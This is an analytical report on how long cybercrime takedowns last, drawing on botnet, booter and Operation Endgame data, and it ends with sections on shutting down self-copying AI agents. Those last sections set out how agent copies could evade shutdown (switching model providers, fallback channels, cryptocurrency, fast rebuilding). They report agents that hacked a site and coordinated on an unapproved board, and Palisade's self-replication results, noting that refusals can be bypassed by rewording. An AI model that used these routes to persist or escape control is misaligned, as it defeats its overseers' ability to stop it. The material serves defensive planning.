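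*U.K. Sanctions Cryptomus for RU Money Laundering* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Cryptomus, a cryptocurrency payment processor, served dozens of Russian exchanges and websites selling cybercrime services. Its business fell sharply when it began asking customers to prove their identity. In 2025 Canada fined it 176 million Canadian dollars. Cryptomus appealed and launched a parallel service, Heleket, which asked for no identification. The number of illicit parties dealing with the two services rose to more than 900 in a single month late that year.

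The identity checks seem to have driven away customers who wanted to stay anonymous, and those customers could switch to Heleket. If the checks had applied to every similar service, they might have done more damage than the fine, which Canada could not collect.

Britain sanctioned Cryptomus on 8 October 2026, and its support bot told a customer that day that it could not process transactions. Richard Sanders, an investigator who had spent months mapping Cryptomus's payments, wrote that "sanctions kill the operation". Garantex is a strong counterexample to that claim, and an outage reported on the first day doesn't show whether Cryptomus will recover.

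Legitimate exchanges can make a removed payment service harder to replace by restricting who can use them. KuCoin stopped serving users in Russia and Belarus in October 2026, the third major platform to announce such restrictions that month, according to The Moscow Times' *Crypto Exchange KuCoin Ends Services for Users in Russia and Belarus* (2026). Such restrictions also shut out people there who have nothing to do with crime.

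### Taking a group's money and closing its payment service

In the Qakbot operation, the FBI seized money that one group had already earned, whereas closing an exchange interrupts the income of every group that relies on it. Freezing balances at Garantex was an action of the second kind, although the exchange's successor gave customers credits that reduced their losses.

Suppose a malware group earns 100,000 dollars a month, spends 30,000 on servers, installations and staff, and has 45,000 saved. If police seize the savings, next month's income still pays the bills. If they close the only service through which the group can get paid, its savings last six weeks. If they do both, it can't pay the next bill. (The same division of savings by costs would apply to an AI agent that paid for its own hosting.)

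If the group finds another exchange after two weeks, it will have spent about 14,000 dollars of its savings and will carry on. With cryptocurrency, it may not have lost any income while it had no exchange, because victims could keep paying into its wallet as it looked for a new one.

The botnet keeps running until the group misses a hosting bill or an unpaid administrator quits. A group with large savings, or with suppliers who accept cryptocurrency directly, could keep it running for much longer than six weeks. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that undermining payments to services that rent out attacks on websites could limit what their operators could do. Those services sell to the public, so they quickly lose customers when they lose a payment account.

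### Signs of success and of displacement

Payments through a service always fall when it is closed, so investigators can't use that drop to judge whether the closure worked. They need to look at the groups that used the service and at the other services those groups might have moved to.

| What to check | Sign that the closure is working | Sign of displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Payments across all services | The groups' total income stays lower for months | Another service gains about as much as the closed one lost |
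| Replacement service | Groups try several, pay higher fees or hold money they can't exchange | A successor opens within days with the same managers or wallets |
| Customers | They abandon purchases or lose their balances | The successor restores their balances |
| Suppliers and advertisers | They complain of late payment and leave | They receive their money on time |
| The malware itself | Updates and new infections decline over the following weeks | Both continue at the old rate |

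After Garantex closed, displacement appeared almost at once on the second and third rows, and Global Ledger's figures suggest a good deal of displacement on the first. None of these accounts covers what happened later to the malware families whose operators had used the exchange.

Investigators could fill in the last row by comparing those families with others that cashed out elsewhere. If updates and new infections fell in both groups after March 2025, something other than Garantex's closure was probably responsible. The comparison would have to leave out any family that lost its servers in the same months, as several did in the May 2025 round of Endgame.

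## Judging how long a takedown lasts

On the day of a takedown, police can report what they seized. It takes weeks or months to see how long the effect lasts, and that requires measurements of the malware's activity from before the takedown. Researchers could track spam after McColo was disconnected because mail companies already counted it every day. Emotet and Qakbot both returned within a year, but that alone doesn't show how much crime the takedowns prevented in the meantime.

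### What to measure before and after

An assessment needs several measures, because a malware operation can recover on one of them and stay weak on another.

| What to count | What a lasting fall suggests | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Live command servers | The operators can't or won't replace their losses | Researchers may not have found the new servers |
| Infected machines | Owners have cleaned or replaced their computers | Machines can stay infected for years with nobody able to command them |
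| New deliveries | The malware has stopped spreading | Operators sometimes pause for their own reasons |
| Customers' activity | Criminals who rented the malware are doing less harm | They may have moved to a supplier nobody is watching |
| Successor families | The same people have not started again | Links between old and new families often rest on investigators' judgement |

The number of infected machines can be a misleading measure of the danger that remains after a takedown. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analyzes data from the Conficker worm's sinkhole and reports that millions of computers were still infected years after defenders set it up, despite large clean-up campaigns. Conficker's operators could not send orders through the sinkholed domains, so the infections outlasted much of the danger. Danger can also return after a successful clean-up. For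 example, an uninstaller may clean most of a botnet in a week, and a new email campaign may then start infecting other people.

Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026) describes a program, built by the security company Proofpoint and IBM's X-Force team, that imitates a computer infected with StealC. It contacted servers run by StealC's customers and collected whatever they sent. Sometimes this was a single program, but often it was a loader that then fetched something else, and one such chain ended in the ransomware LockBit Black. StealC samples also contain campaign and customer numbers, so by running the program every week after a takedown, the researchers could see which customers had returned and what they were installing.

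The last row of the table matters most over several years. The Brussels Times reported that in June 2026 Europol linked SocGholish to Evil Corp, the Russian group it also holds responsible for Dridex. If Europol is right, anyone who tracked only Dridex after the 2015 sinkhole would have missed what the group did next.

Each count needs a baseline of at least a few months before the takedown, and preferably the same months of the previous year as well. Tracking similar malware that police left alone also provides a useful comparison.

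### Why seized servers are a measure of effort

A less successful takedown can produce a higher count of seized servers. Suppose a malware family needs 20 command servers. Police seize all 20, the operators give up, and police report seizing 20 servers. Against another family of the same size, police seize 20 servers every Monday for ten weeks, and each time the operators replace them by Tuesday. Police then report seizing 200 servers, although the family was offline for only one day in seven.

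Totals also depend on what the authorities include. In June 2026, officials first reported 106 servers and domains for SocGholish. ESET's figures for Amadey and StealC add roughly 250, for a total of about 356, but the official total for all three families was 468. The remaining hundred or so may be machines that did something other than send commands, and losing them might not interrupt a botnet.

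Counts of victims vary even more. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) described the data stolen in the November 2026 round of Endgame as belonging to 6.4 million victims. Network Security Magazine's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers* reported 6.4 million logins from more than 40,000 victims. That would average up to 160 logins per victim, which is plausible because the June round recovered about 27 million credentials from more than 385,000 systems, or roughly 70 per system. Neither victim count shows how many people the takedown protected.

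Even a count of machines freed from criminal control should be compared with the total number infected. In the June action, Microsoft identified over 18,000 victim computers and cut them off from the criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers*. If those computers were among the 140,000 infections Microsoft had counted in early May, they made up about 13 per cent of them. Other infected computers may also have lost contact with the criminals when the servers went offline, without Microsoft identifying them.

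### A decade of spam

The longest record of what takedowns achieve comes from spam. In *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues used a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had published or used. Over ten years it received more than 127 billion messages from 440 million IP addresses, which the researchers traced to 260 internet providers in 60 countries.

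They then calculated what they call a provider's "wickedness", which is

W = A / C,

where A is the number of its addresses that sent spam and C is its number of customers. A provider with a million customers and 500 spam-sending addresses has a wickedness of 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent. Dividing by customers allows a fair comparison between large and small providers, and stops a growing provider from looking worse simply because it has more computers. The researchers averaged the daily counts over each week to reduce double counting.

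Simple before-and-after comparisons work badly with these data. Most providers changed little from one week to the next, but a few changed enormously. The wickedness of one provider in Pakistan rose more than 800-fold in a single week in April 2011. A spike like that could hide the effect of a successful takedown, or make a useless one look successful when the spike ended.

Edwards and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that uses past spam levels to predict later ones. A much simplified version is

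ln W(t) = a + b × ln W(t − 1) + c × D(t),

where W(t) is this week's wickedness and W(t − 1) is last week's. D is 1 in the weeks after a takedown and 0 in other weeks. If c is clearly negative, spam was lower after the takedown than the previous week's level would lead us to expect. Testing different periods after the takedown shows when the effect fades. The full model also takes account of outside factors that might explain a change.

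Most takedowns reduced spam in the short term, but only a few had a lasting effect. Ife and colleagues write that the effect of most takedowns was minimal after six weeks, and that those involving a seizure appeared to work best over the long term. Seizure itself may not be the reason. Police can seize servers only where they have good evidence and a cooperative court, and in such cases they may also know who the operators are.

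The effects also varied by place. Some takedowns that reduced spam worldwide were followed by increases in particular countries or regions. A police force that measured spam only in its own country could therefore conclude that a takedown had failed when it had reduced the world total.

Spam also fell for reasons unrelated to takedowns. The researchers found a statistically significant change in late 2010, after which overall spam levels declined. They mention better filtering and pressure on card payments as possible causes. A model that didn't allow for this decline would make a takedown shortly before it look more durable than it was.

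The main weakness is that all the data came from one trap, which may have attracted only a few unsophisticated gangs. The trap's trend matched the figures from Spamhaus until mid-2012, when Spamhaus recorded a brief rise and the trap did not. Spam is also a poor measure of malware that quietly steals passwords.

### Dridex, Dorkbot and Upatre

Ife and colleagues studied malware itself, using the download records described earlier. Police and security companies acted against three operations in late 2015, and the records show a different response to each.

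Defenders ran a sinkhole and clean-up campaign against Dridex from 9 October to 8 December. During those 60 days, the number of servers and web addresses delivering Dridex rose steadily. The number peaked around the end of February 2016 and then declined for months. Dridex also began to install other criminals' malware, including competing banking trojans, in short bursts. Researchers had not seen it do this before.

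The operators may have been retaliating. They had reason to expect trouble, since police had arrested one of them in August and the National Crime Agency had run its own sinkhole in September. Ife and colleagues also found more Dridex servers in the United States and Britain, the countries leading the campaign. But the sinkhole may have missed the delivery servers that Ife and colleagues were measuring. The weekly records also start on 1 October, which leaves only two observations from before the campaign, too few to rule out that Dridex was already growing.

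Dorkbot, a worm that stole data and installed other malware, lost servers to a seizure and a sinkhole around 3 December. Its use of delivery servers dropped sharply but briefly, and the number of downloads hardly changed. Dorkbot's activity had also varied widely before the takedown. Three weeks earlier, it had moved its main deliveries from a German domain to a Polish server, so its later moves to France and the Netherlands may have been routine.

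Upatre seems to be the clearest success, although police arrested Dyre's operators and did not act against Upatre itself. After the arrests, the number of Upatre downloads and servers fell quickly until late December. This may be because Dyre's operators had been Upatre's main customers, so it had less to deliver once they were gone. That would reverse the usual reasoning for taking down a loader, which is that removing the supplier hurts its customers. The download records can't confirm this explanation because they contain almost no Dyre.

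Upatre also shows that the choice of measure can change whether a takedown appears to last. From mid-April 2016, the number of domains delivering Upatre rose while the number of IP addresses kept falling, because it had moved from email services to automatically generated domains on fewer machines. A researcher who counted only domains would have reported a recovery, while one who counted only IP addresses would have reported a lasting fall.

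Ife and colleagues think the sharp falls for Dorkbot and Upatre fit the earlier finding that seizures have the strongest effects. Three cases add little evidence for this, especially because Dorkbot's fall was brief and the Dyre operation combined a seizure with arrests. The researchers say they can only speculate about causes. They also warn that police may target unusual botnets, so the results may not apply to others.

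### Two strikes on paid denial-of-service sites

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) has better data, but on a different criminal trade. It covers booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and some customers are teenagers who want to knock opponents out of online games. Booters are not malware families, though some use botnets. Like loaders, they sell a criminal service to customers who could not easily build it themselves.

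On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, taking about half of all working booters offline. On 5 May 2023, American authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters. Nine of those booters had already lost domains in December.

Several of the researchers had worked with the police on the operation. They tested and ranked booters before the seizures, and the team hosted the page that visitors to the seized domains landed on, so they could count every visit. This role gave them unusually good access. It could also have tempted them to overstate the operation's success, but the results they reported were mostly disappointing.

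| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters whose domains the authorities seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time from seizure to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to return | 8 hours | 2 hours |

The booters that survived December probably had more determined operators, which would help explain why every booter returned in May. The operators had also become quicker at setting up a new site once they had registered a domain, and some kept spare domains ready.

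Most visitors did not follow the booters to their new domains. The domains that police seized in December had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. The replacements settled at about 5,000, even though most had nearly the same name. Vu and colleagues put the reduction at 80 to 90 per cent. Over two months, activity on the booters' Telegram channels also fell, from about 1,000 messages a week to 300. So a booter could be back online within a day and still lose most of its business.

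The researchers used four sets of records to find out whether people launched fewer attacks. Two came from decoy machines, HOPSCOTCH and AmpPot, which attackers mistake for servers they can misuse. The third came from customers of the network company NETSCOUT, and the fourth from totals that booters published on their own websites.

They fitted a model that allowed for trends and seasons. The model uses logarithms, so HOPSCOTCH's coefficient of −0.4991 means a fall of 1 − e^−0.4991, or about 39 per cent. The table below converts the other coefficients in the same way. For NETSCOUT, the table covers only attacks that use UDP, the type of traffic most closely associated with booters.

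| Data | Weekly attacks before and after December 2022 | Modelled change after the seizures | Modelled change at Christmas 2021, with no takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOPSCOTCH | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | +24%, not significant |
| NETSCOUT | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own figures | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −9%, not significant |

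The last column weakens the case for a large effect. In two of the four datasets, attacks had fallen by about as much the previous Christmas, when police had seized nothing. The records cover only two Christmases, so even a good model can't separate the effect of the season from that of the seizures with much confidence. Vu and colleagues still think the takedown contributed, because all four datasets show a significant fall in December 2022, but they treat the estimates as an upper bound. The estimates are also very uncertain. The 95 per cent range for HOPSCOTCH runs from a fall of about 3 per cent to one of about 62 per cent.

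The attacks returned to their earlier level within about six weeks, and in the HOPSCOTCH data they went above it. The May seizures had no statistically significant effect in any of the datasets. If attacks had stayed 39 per cent lower for the full six weeks, police would have prevented

0.39 × 6/52 = 0.045,

or about 4.5 per cent of a normal year's attacks. The real saving was probably smaller, because attacks recovered gradually.

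Attacks recovered even though the seized booters did not regain their visitors, partly because the two largest booters, which claimed over half of all attacks, survived both rounds. Unlike a large booter after a similar takedown in 2018, these two did not take over their rivals' customers after the first round. New small booters started up instead. About a quarter of the addresses that visited seized sites visited more than one of them, so many customers already knew of alternatives.

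Some booters also depended on larger ones, whose attacks they resold through an automated connection. Ten of the seized services received 97 per cent of the automated requests that the researchers recorded. Requests fell by about 80 per cent within a week of the December seizures, presumably because most of those users noticed that the services had gone, but one user's software was still sending about 500 a day months later. A planner looking for shared dependencies would start with the booters that supply others, though the researchers could not tell which resellers stopped and which found another supplier.

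### Operation Endgame's repeated strikes

Operation Endgame has lasted longer and targeted more serious crime. Its main rounds so far are listed below. The 2024 and 2025 figures are those Europol and Eurojust announced.

| Round | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Arrests | Funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, Smokeloader, Bumblebee, Trickbot | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | 4 | No total given |
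| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Latrodectus, Qakbot, HijackLoader, DanaBot, Trickbot, WarmCookie | About 300 | 650 | Warrants for 20 people | €3.5 million seized |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | Over 1,000 | 20 | 1 | No total given |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 | No figure given | Over €41 million restricted |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | 257 | None reported | No total given |

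Police chose these groupings, so the table doesn't show that the families in a row shared infrastructure. Police struck Bumblebee and Trickbot in both 2024 and 2025. They also targeted Qakbot in 2025, less than two years after the FBI had taken it over, and StealC twice in 2026. A repeat appearance usually means that part of the operation had survived, though police may also return to a family to charge more of the people behind it. The absence of IcedID or Pikabot from later rounds is weaker evidence that they stayed down, since police may have had other priorities.

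StealC's return is the best documented. About 20 weeks after the June action, investigators dismantled another 102 servers connected with it. We can't tell whether StealC had fully recovered, because the June figure of nearly 200 command servers also included Amadey's. But customers run their own servers, as LeMagIT's *Opération Endgame* points out, so a strike on those servers left the sellers free to supply the same customers again.

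Network Security Magazine reports that StealC's operators had moved partly to Virtualine, the bulletproof host that Dutch police raided in late October. If so, StealC lost servers to three operations in five months, one of which targeted its host. Combining operations this way would be useful, because police would be removing the host that customers had fled to. But two weeks after the raid, investigators still found 102 servers to dismantle, so Virtualine was evidently not StealC's only host.

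Gootloader depended heavily on hacked websites, where its operators planted fake legal documents. Police cleaned 681 of these sites in November. Otto cites the US Department of Justice as saying that Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018 and caused about $28.8 million in losses. The clean-up may slow new infections for a while, but Infobae's *Desmantelan redes de malware que robaban contraseñas* (2026) notes that Europol reported no arrests, and Dutch police were still investigating Gootloader's main suspect.

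How often police strike matters as much as how hard. If each strike reduces activity by a fraction d for L weeks, and police strike every I weeks, the average reduction is

d × L / I,

as long as L is no longer than I. Suppose a strike cuts activity by 40 per cent for six weeks. With one strike every 20 weeks, the interval between the two StealC actions, the average reduction is 0.4 × 6/20, or 12 per cent. With a strike every six weeks it would be 40 per cent.

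Police could hardly keep up that pace, because some of these investigations take years. The formula also assumes that each strike works as well as the last, but the second round against booters, less than five months after the first, achieved almost nothing measurable, perhaps because the less committed operators had already left. Repeated strikes could instead have a growing effect if they exhaust the operators or drive away their customers, but nobody has published the weekly counts that would show whether Endgame's strikes are becoming more or less effective.

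### Faster rebuilding with AI

These estimates of recovery time come largely from a period when people rebuilt servers by hand. The security company Trend Micro described a case in 2026 in which an AI tool rebuilt a botnet's servers in about six minutes. In May 2023, the median booter took two hours to reopen after registering a new domain.

That comparison exaggerates the likely change in total recovery time. The same booters took a median of 42 hours to return after the seizure, so most of the delay probably came before their operators registered a domain. The operators had to notice the loss and decide whether to continue, and some may have waited to see whether police would make arrests. Cutting the last two hours to six minutes would shorten the 42 hours only to about 40. The booters' customers also stayed away for months after the sites reopened.

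Faster rebuilding would matter more to a botnet whose infected computers can find a new server on their own through a fallback channel. If that channel works, the botnet is idle only until its operators have a server ready, so a six-minute rebuild would mean almost no downtime. Emotet had no fallback in January 2021, so a tool that built servers in minutes would not have restored its operators' contact with infected computers.

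AI could also make it less boring and expensive for operators to recover from repeated takedowns. Vu and colleagues note that cybercriminals sometimes burn out, and rebuilding the same system after every police action is tedious. If software does the rebuilding, operators who would otherwise have quit may carry on. We can't tell from one case how common this is, or how well the tool would work on a system that its operators had not documented. But the example does strengthen the argument for closing fallback channels along with the servers.

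### Do takedowns achieve enough?

The evidence supports critics of takedowns. In both the spam and booter studies, most of the measurable effect disappeared within about six weeks. Police struck the booter trade in 2018 and again on a larger scale in 2022, and it recovered in about the same time after each. Vu and colleagues suggest that new suppliers appeared because demand remained. Some takedowns may also cause harm. Spam increased in some countries, and Dridex's operators may have expanded in retaliation.

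A takedown with a temporary effect can still prevent some crimes. A company whose network was safe for six weeks may have used the time to replace a vulnerable server. Police also try to time their operations against booters for the Christmas holidays, when they expect more gaming and more attacks. But to judge whether a takedown was worthwhile, we also need to compare these benefits with the effort it took, which the studies don't do. Six weeks of relief may justify a few days of work, but it is less likely to justify a four-year investigation.

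The evidence that takedowns damage trust is better. Nearly half the booters that police struck in December 2022 never came back, and those that did lost most of their visitors. The researchers paraphrase one operator as writing the next day that the income was risky and unsustainable. On a large hacking forum, far fewer people than five years earlier assumed that booters were legal or that police ignored them.

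The seizures were only part of that campaign. The National Crime Agency also ran fake booters that collected registrations and then warned the users. They attracted about 7,000 visits in two months, though interest faded after roughly a week. An earlier British campaign used search advertisements, costing only a few thousand pounds, to warn people looking for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks elsewhere continued to rise. The effect ended soon after the advertisements did, but it lasted several times longer than that of the seizures. Some of a takedown's apparent effect may therefore come from the publicity and warnings around it, which police could repeat more cheaply.

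Arrests are harder to assess. They can remove skills and contacts that a new server can't replace, and the fall in Upatre after the Dyre arrests is consistent with that. But Upatre was spreading through new channels by April. Arresting one seller in a competitive market can also send customers to the others, which is why Vu and colleagues think individual arrests may generally be ineffective. None of the studies separates the effect of an arrest from that of a seizure on the same day.

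Europol said in a statement quoted by ITPro that the June 2026 round, which struck several families at once, had "increased friction for cyber criminals", making it harder for attacks to succeed, spread or recover. That may well be true, but Europol supported it with counts of servers, domains and recovered data, which do not measure friction. Better evidence would be rising prices for installations, longer gaps between a customer's campaigns, or customers who disappear from every family that researchers can observe.

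On present evidence, taking down a criminal service seems likely to reduce the total volume of crime for weeks and to damage the operators it hits for longer. Much stronger evidence would be needed to claim permanent success. The return of a familiar name is not enough to show that a takedown failed completely, because a service can come back with a fifth of its former traffic.

StealC may offer the best chance of learning more about how long a takedown lasts, because researchers can already imitate an infected computer and distinguish one customer from another, and police have struck it twice. Weekly counts of active customers, from before June 2026 until several months after November, would show whether those customers returned after each strike. The same counts for a similar infostealer that police left alone would help show whether the strikes caused any change.

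## What copies of an AI agent have in common

Each StealC customer runs separate servers, so one customer's botnet can survive the loss of another's. Copies of an AI agent may share more, since a new copy often starts with the accounts and access its predecessor was using. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper on when such copies multiply faster than they disappear, treats the model, memory, tools and computing power needed to set up another agent as a single unit. A takedown planner would list these parts separately, because different companies may supply them and each can withdraw only its own.

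### Scaffold copies and weight copies

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program and text files that give the model its memory, tools and instructions. If an agent copies only its scaffold, the result is a scaffold copy, which still calls a company's model over the internet. A weight copy also includes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to text, so it can run the model on its own machine.

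Scaffold copies are small. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents, stores what makes a particular agent distinctive in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. Anyone can download the rest. Without hacking anything, an agent with its owner's cloud login could rent a server, install OpenClaw, upload the files and start a second agent with the same instructions.

Weight copies are far larger than text files. A model used in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) has weights that take up about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times the size of the text files. On a home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, the text files would take 0.04 seconds and the weights about 26 hours. Data centres have much faster connections, but the receiving machine also needs powerful graphics processors to run the model.

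### Who could revoke each dependency

The table lists what each kind of copy needs and who could take it away.

| Dependency | Scaffold copy | Weight copy | Who could revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Calls a company's model at every step | Runs the weights on its own machine | The model company, for scaffold copies only |
| Credentials | A model access key, and logins for other services | Logins for any outside services it uses | The account holder or the company that issued them |
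| Host | Almost any small server | A machine with enough graphics memory | The hosting company or the machine's owner |
| Funds | Pays for model use and usually for hosting | Pays for hosting, unless it runs on a hacked machine | A card issuer, an exchange or the issuer of a stablecoin |
| Communication channel | Needs a connection to the model company, but not to other copies | Needs none to keep running | The operator of the service, or a network operator |

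A model access key is a string of characters that identifies a customer to the model company. Revoking an inherited key cuts off every copy that uses it, but if one copy has created a new key under the same account, the company must close the account to stop that copy too. A copy that has opened its own account would still have access after both steps.

The owner of the first agent may be able to act sooner than any company. If the copies run on the owner's cloud account and are paid for with the owner's credit card, the owner can cancel both. But this only works if the owner knows about the copies and wants them to stop.

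Shared code contributed little to joint takedowns of malware botnets. Shared text could matter more for scaffold copies, because a scaffold usually sends its instructions to the model company along with its requests. After identifying one copy, the company could search for the same wording in requests from other accounts and refuse those too. It would have to avoid blocking lawful agents that use the same standard text, and the search might miss a copy that had rewritten its instructions.

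A model company doesn't have that opportunity with weight copies. The publisher of an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) can stop offering the download, but can't switch off copies that other people are already running. The machine's owner or hosting company can still stop a copy, though if the machine was hacked, the owner would first have to discover the intrusion.

A copy on a hacked machine needs less money because the machine's owner pays for the electricity. Renting a machine is expensive for a copy with little income. Air and colleagues put the price of a processor that can run a smaller model at 1 to 2 dollars an hour, or 720 to 1,440 dollars for a 30-day month. A copy with 1,000 dollars and no income could rent one for three to six weeks. A scaffold copy can use a cheap or even free server, but it also has to pay for the model.

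The last row of the table shows the biggest difference between AI copies and a botnet. Infected computers usually sit idle without their command server, whereas an AI copy can keep working from the instructions in its own files.

Copies that work together still need a way to exchange messages, and they may all use the same one. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the hack on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used it, according to a summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026). Removing the board would have taken away their shared channel, but each agent could have continued alone for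 as long as OpenAI kept that agent running.

### Four routes to shutting down scaffold copies

If scaffold copies are running unsupervised on rented servers, hosting companies could shut down the servers, model companies could refuse the copies' requests, and payment services could cut off their money. Defenders could also look for a security flaw in the scaffold.

Hosting companies would first have to find the copies, which look much like any other cloud program that calls a language model. A copy that causes no obvious harm may attract no complaints. If the host shuts it down, another copy with a suitable login could upload the same small files to a different host. The six-minute rebuild of a botnet's servers suggests this could be quick. Shutdown would be even harder on a distributed hosting system, where no single company controls the machines.

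Model companies may be in a stronger position. If only a few of them offer models that can run an agent for days without help, those few can stop most scaffold copies, wherever the copies are hosted. Spam sellers similarly depended on a handful of banks.

The main objection is that a scaffold can switch to another company's model, often by changing a few settings. The spam sellers' moves from bank to bank partly support this objection. A copy could also switch to an open model on a machine it controls. Once copies use different models and companies, no single refusal can stop them all. Copies might also make their requests harder to recognise.

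But a copy that has lost its only model cannot work out how to get another, because a scaffold without a model is an ordinary program. Someone must have set up an alternative in advance, or another copy must still be working and able to help. A second provider is therefore a fallback channel, and a planner would need to know whether each copy already has a working account with one. If several copies share a login for their second account, revoking both accounts could still stop them together.

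The few-companies argument also depends on how far open models lag behind. In Air and colleagues' experiment, a fairly small open model copied itself as often as OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.4 installed another model. This suggests that model companies could lose some of their leverage as open models improve. But the experiment tested one narrow task, and it doesn't show that the open model could manage money or deal with hosting companies for months.

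Payment services could cancel an ordinary card fairly easily. Cryptocurrency is harder to control, especially if agents can move to new tokens faster than anyone can block the old ones. Copies might earn money by doing small jobs, asking for donations or running scams. Like Garantex's customers, they could also switch to another payment service.

A flaw in a shared scaffold could expose many copies at once, as with StealC's control panel. Defenders would still have to reach each copy, and they might need a warrant, as they did for Emotet. The developers of a popular scaffold also fix flaws to protect lawful users, and those fixes would protect any unsupervised copies that install them.

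### Malware that calls a language model

Some malware already uses language models, so its weaknesses preview these problems. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched a year of files on the malware-scanning site VirusTotal. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, reports that malware authors often build access keys and prompts (the written instructions for the model) directly into their programs, where defenders can search for them.

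A built-in key also makes the malware fragile. *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (Paganini, 2025) describes LameHug, which uses a model hosted through Hugging Face to write its commands. If Hugging Face revoked the key, every installation of LameHug that relied on it would lose access to the model. By contrast, the ransomware PromptLock runs its model locally, so it doesn't need a company's permission for each request. The two programs differ in the same way as scaffold copies and weight copies, although neither is an agent that copies itself.

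The search found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Paganini explains that most were harmless leaks, in which a key had ended up in a file without malicious purpose. There was also only a little more than one file per key. Even if every file had been malicious, revoking one key would typically have affected only one or two files, though a single malicious file could be running on many computers.

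SentinelLABS' searches also led to MalTerminal, possibly the earliest known malware that uses a language model. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate ransomware or a remote-control program, but the researchers found no evidence that anyone had deployed it. MalTerminal relied on a version of OpenAI's interface that the company had marked for retirement, so such malware can lose access to its model through routine maintenance, without a takedown. SentinelLABS considered the use of such malware limited and largely experimental in 2025.

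An OpenAI account can also serve as a command channel. Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) describes a backdoor, a program that gives intruders continuing access to a computer. According to Microsoft, one part of SesameOp used an OpenAI service to store or relay commands, which the malware then collected and ran. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Hijack OpenAI API in Stealthy New Backdoor Attack* explains that the malware uploaded the results to the intruders' account.

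Microsoft told OpenAI what it had found, and OpenAI disabled a key and an account that the intruders appeared to have used. Any infected computer with no other route to the intruders would then have stopped receiving orders. OpenAI could do this without seizing a server because it controlled the account. It planned to retire the service in August 2026 anyway, so the intruders would eventually have needed another channel.

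This is good evidence that a company can remove a dependency quickly once somebody has identified it. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, because SesameOp used the account only to pass messages, while an agent that lost its model would also lose its ability to plan.

### Weight copies in Palisade's experiment

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested whether agents could make weight copies without human help. They told each agent to break into a test server, install a model and scaffold there, and start the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The open models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT agents copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead, because the companies that make Claude and GPT keep those models' weights private.

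| Model running the agent | Successes | Share of runs without a refusal | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
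| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The third column is the better measure of ability, but the last column shows how much refusals mattered. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, but these refusals offer weak protection because they were inconsistent, rewording the task could avoid them, and people can remove an open model's safety training.

The 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 is the rate at which a Claude agent installed a Qwen model. Claude itself did not escape from Anthropic, its developer. Anthropic could have stopped the agent during the installation by refusing its requests, but once the Qwen copy was running, Anthropic could no longer affect it.

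The researchers also tested whether an agent could copy itself along a chain of four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one prompt to a Qwen3.6-27B agent on the first machine. It installed a copy of its model and scaffold on the second machine, and each new copy did the same on the next machine until there was one on the fourth. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help. The last copy was working when the researchers ended the experiment.

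Longer chains are less likely to succeed, because each copy has to complete the whole task again. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-122B-A10B separately on three successive steps and found success rates of 19, 9 and 6 per cent, leaving out refusals. If each copy made one attempt and the results were independent, the chance of completing all three steps would be

0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. A copy that could try repeatedly would have better odds, as would a more capable model.

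### What the weight copies still shared

Air and colleagues write that a weight copy has no external dependencies after the transfer. This is true of its model access, which depends on neither the machine it came from nor a model company. In the four-machine chain, losing the first machine would not have stopped the other three. Copies can therefore belong to the same lineage without relying on a common component whose loss would stop them all.

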